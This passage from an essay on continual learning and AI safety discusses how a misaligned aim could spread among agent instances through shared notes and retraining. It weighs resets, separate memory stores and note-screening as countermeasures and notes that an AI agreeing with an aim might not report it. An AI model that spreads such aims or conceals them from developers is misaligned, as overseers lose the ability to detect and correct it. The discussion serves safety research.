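Experiments with several rounds of training have measured only skills. Chen and colleagues ran three rounds and Gou and colleagues ran five, and neither group reports whether the agents' values changed. A direct test would be to give one agent in a hundred an aim, let all of them work and write notes, train a new model on the results, and count how many of its instances pursue the aim. Repeating this for several rounds would give an estimate of $k$.

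Developers can also reset a model. Mallen points out that the AI wasn't badly misaligned at the start, so they can nearly always go back to that version. If they reset it after five rounds with $k=2$, when about 3% of instances had the aim, the share would fall back to one in 1,000. If resets happen on a fixed schedule, nobody needs to notice the problem first. But the developers would have to discard the notes and sessions from those five rounds, or at least screen them, since training the old model on the same data could bring the aim back. They would lose useful lessons, which gives a company a reason to put off resetting.

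Mallen suggests several other precautions. Developers can divide agents among separate memory stores, so that an aim in one store can't spread to the others. They can use software to find notes that other notes mention unusually often. They can also ask the AI to check its memory for spreading aims, though an AI that agrees with an aim on reading it may choose not to report it.

### What could improve

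The same five steps could spread a good aim. Suppose an agent deploys a faulty change, realises it should have told the user about a failed test, and records this in a note. Training on the note could make every later instance more open about failures. Value systematization could also improve a model's values, for example by resolving contradictions between its rules in a way people would endorse.

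Faster correction of faults is the main safety benefit that depends on changing the weights. A correction made by quick retraining would reach every instance, whereas a company that releases a new model only twice a year may leave a known fault in place for months.

The other benefits that *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes come mostly from memory that people can read. Notes give developers something to monitor besides an agent's reasoning and actions, and a comment on the essay suggests that what an agent chooses to remember may be harder to fake than what it tells people. An agent that remembers its past work could also explain its decisions better, if it is honest. Some systems now remove a model's reasoning from its context after each answer, so the model may no longer have its reasons available when someone later asks why it did something. An agent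 that skipped the staging tests because of a note could point to that note, if it was still in memory.
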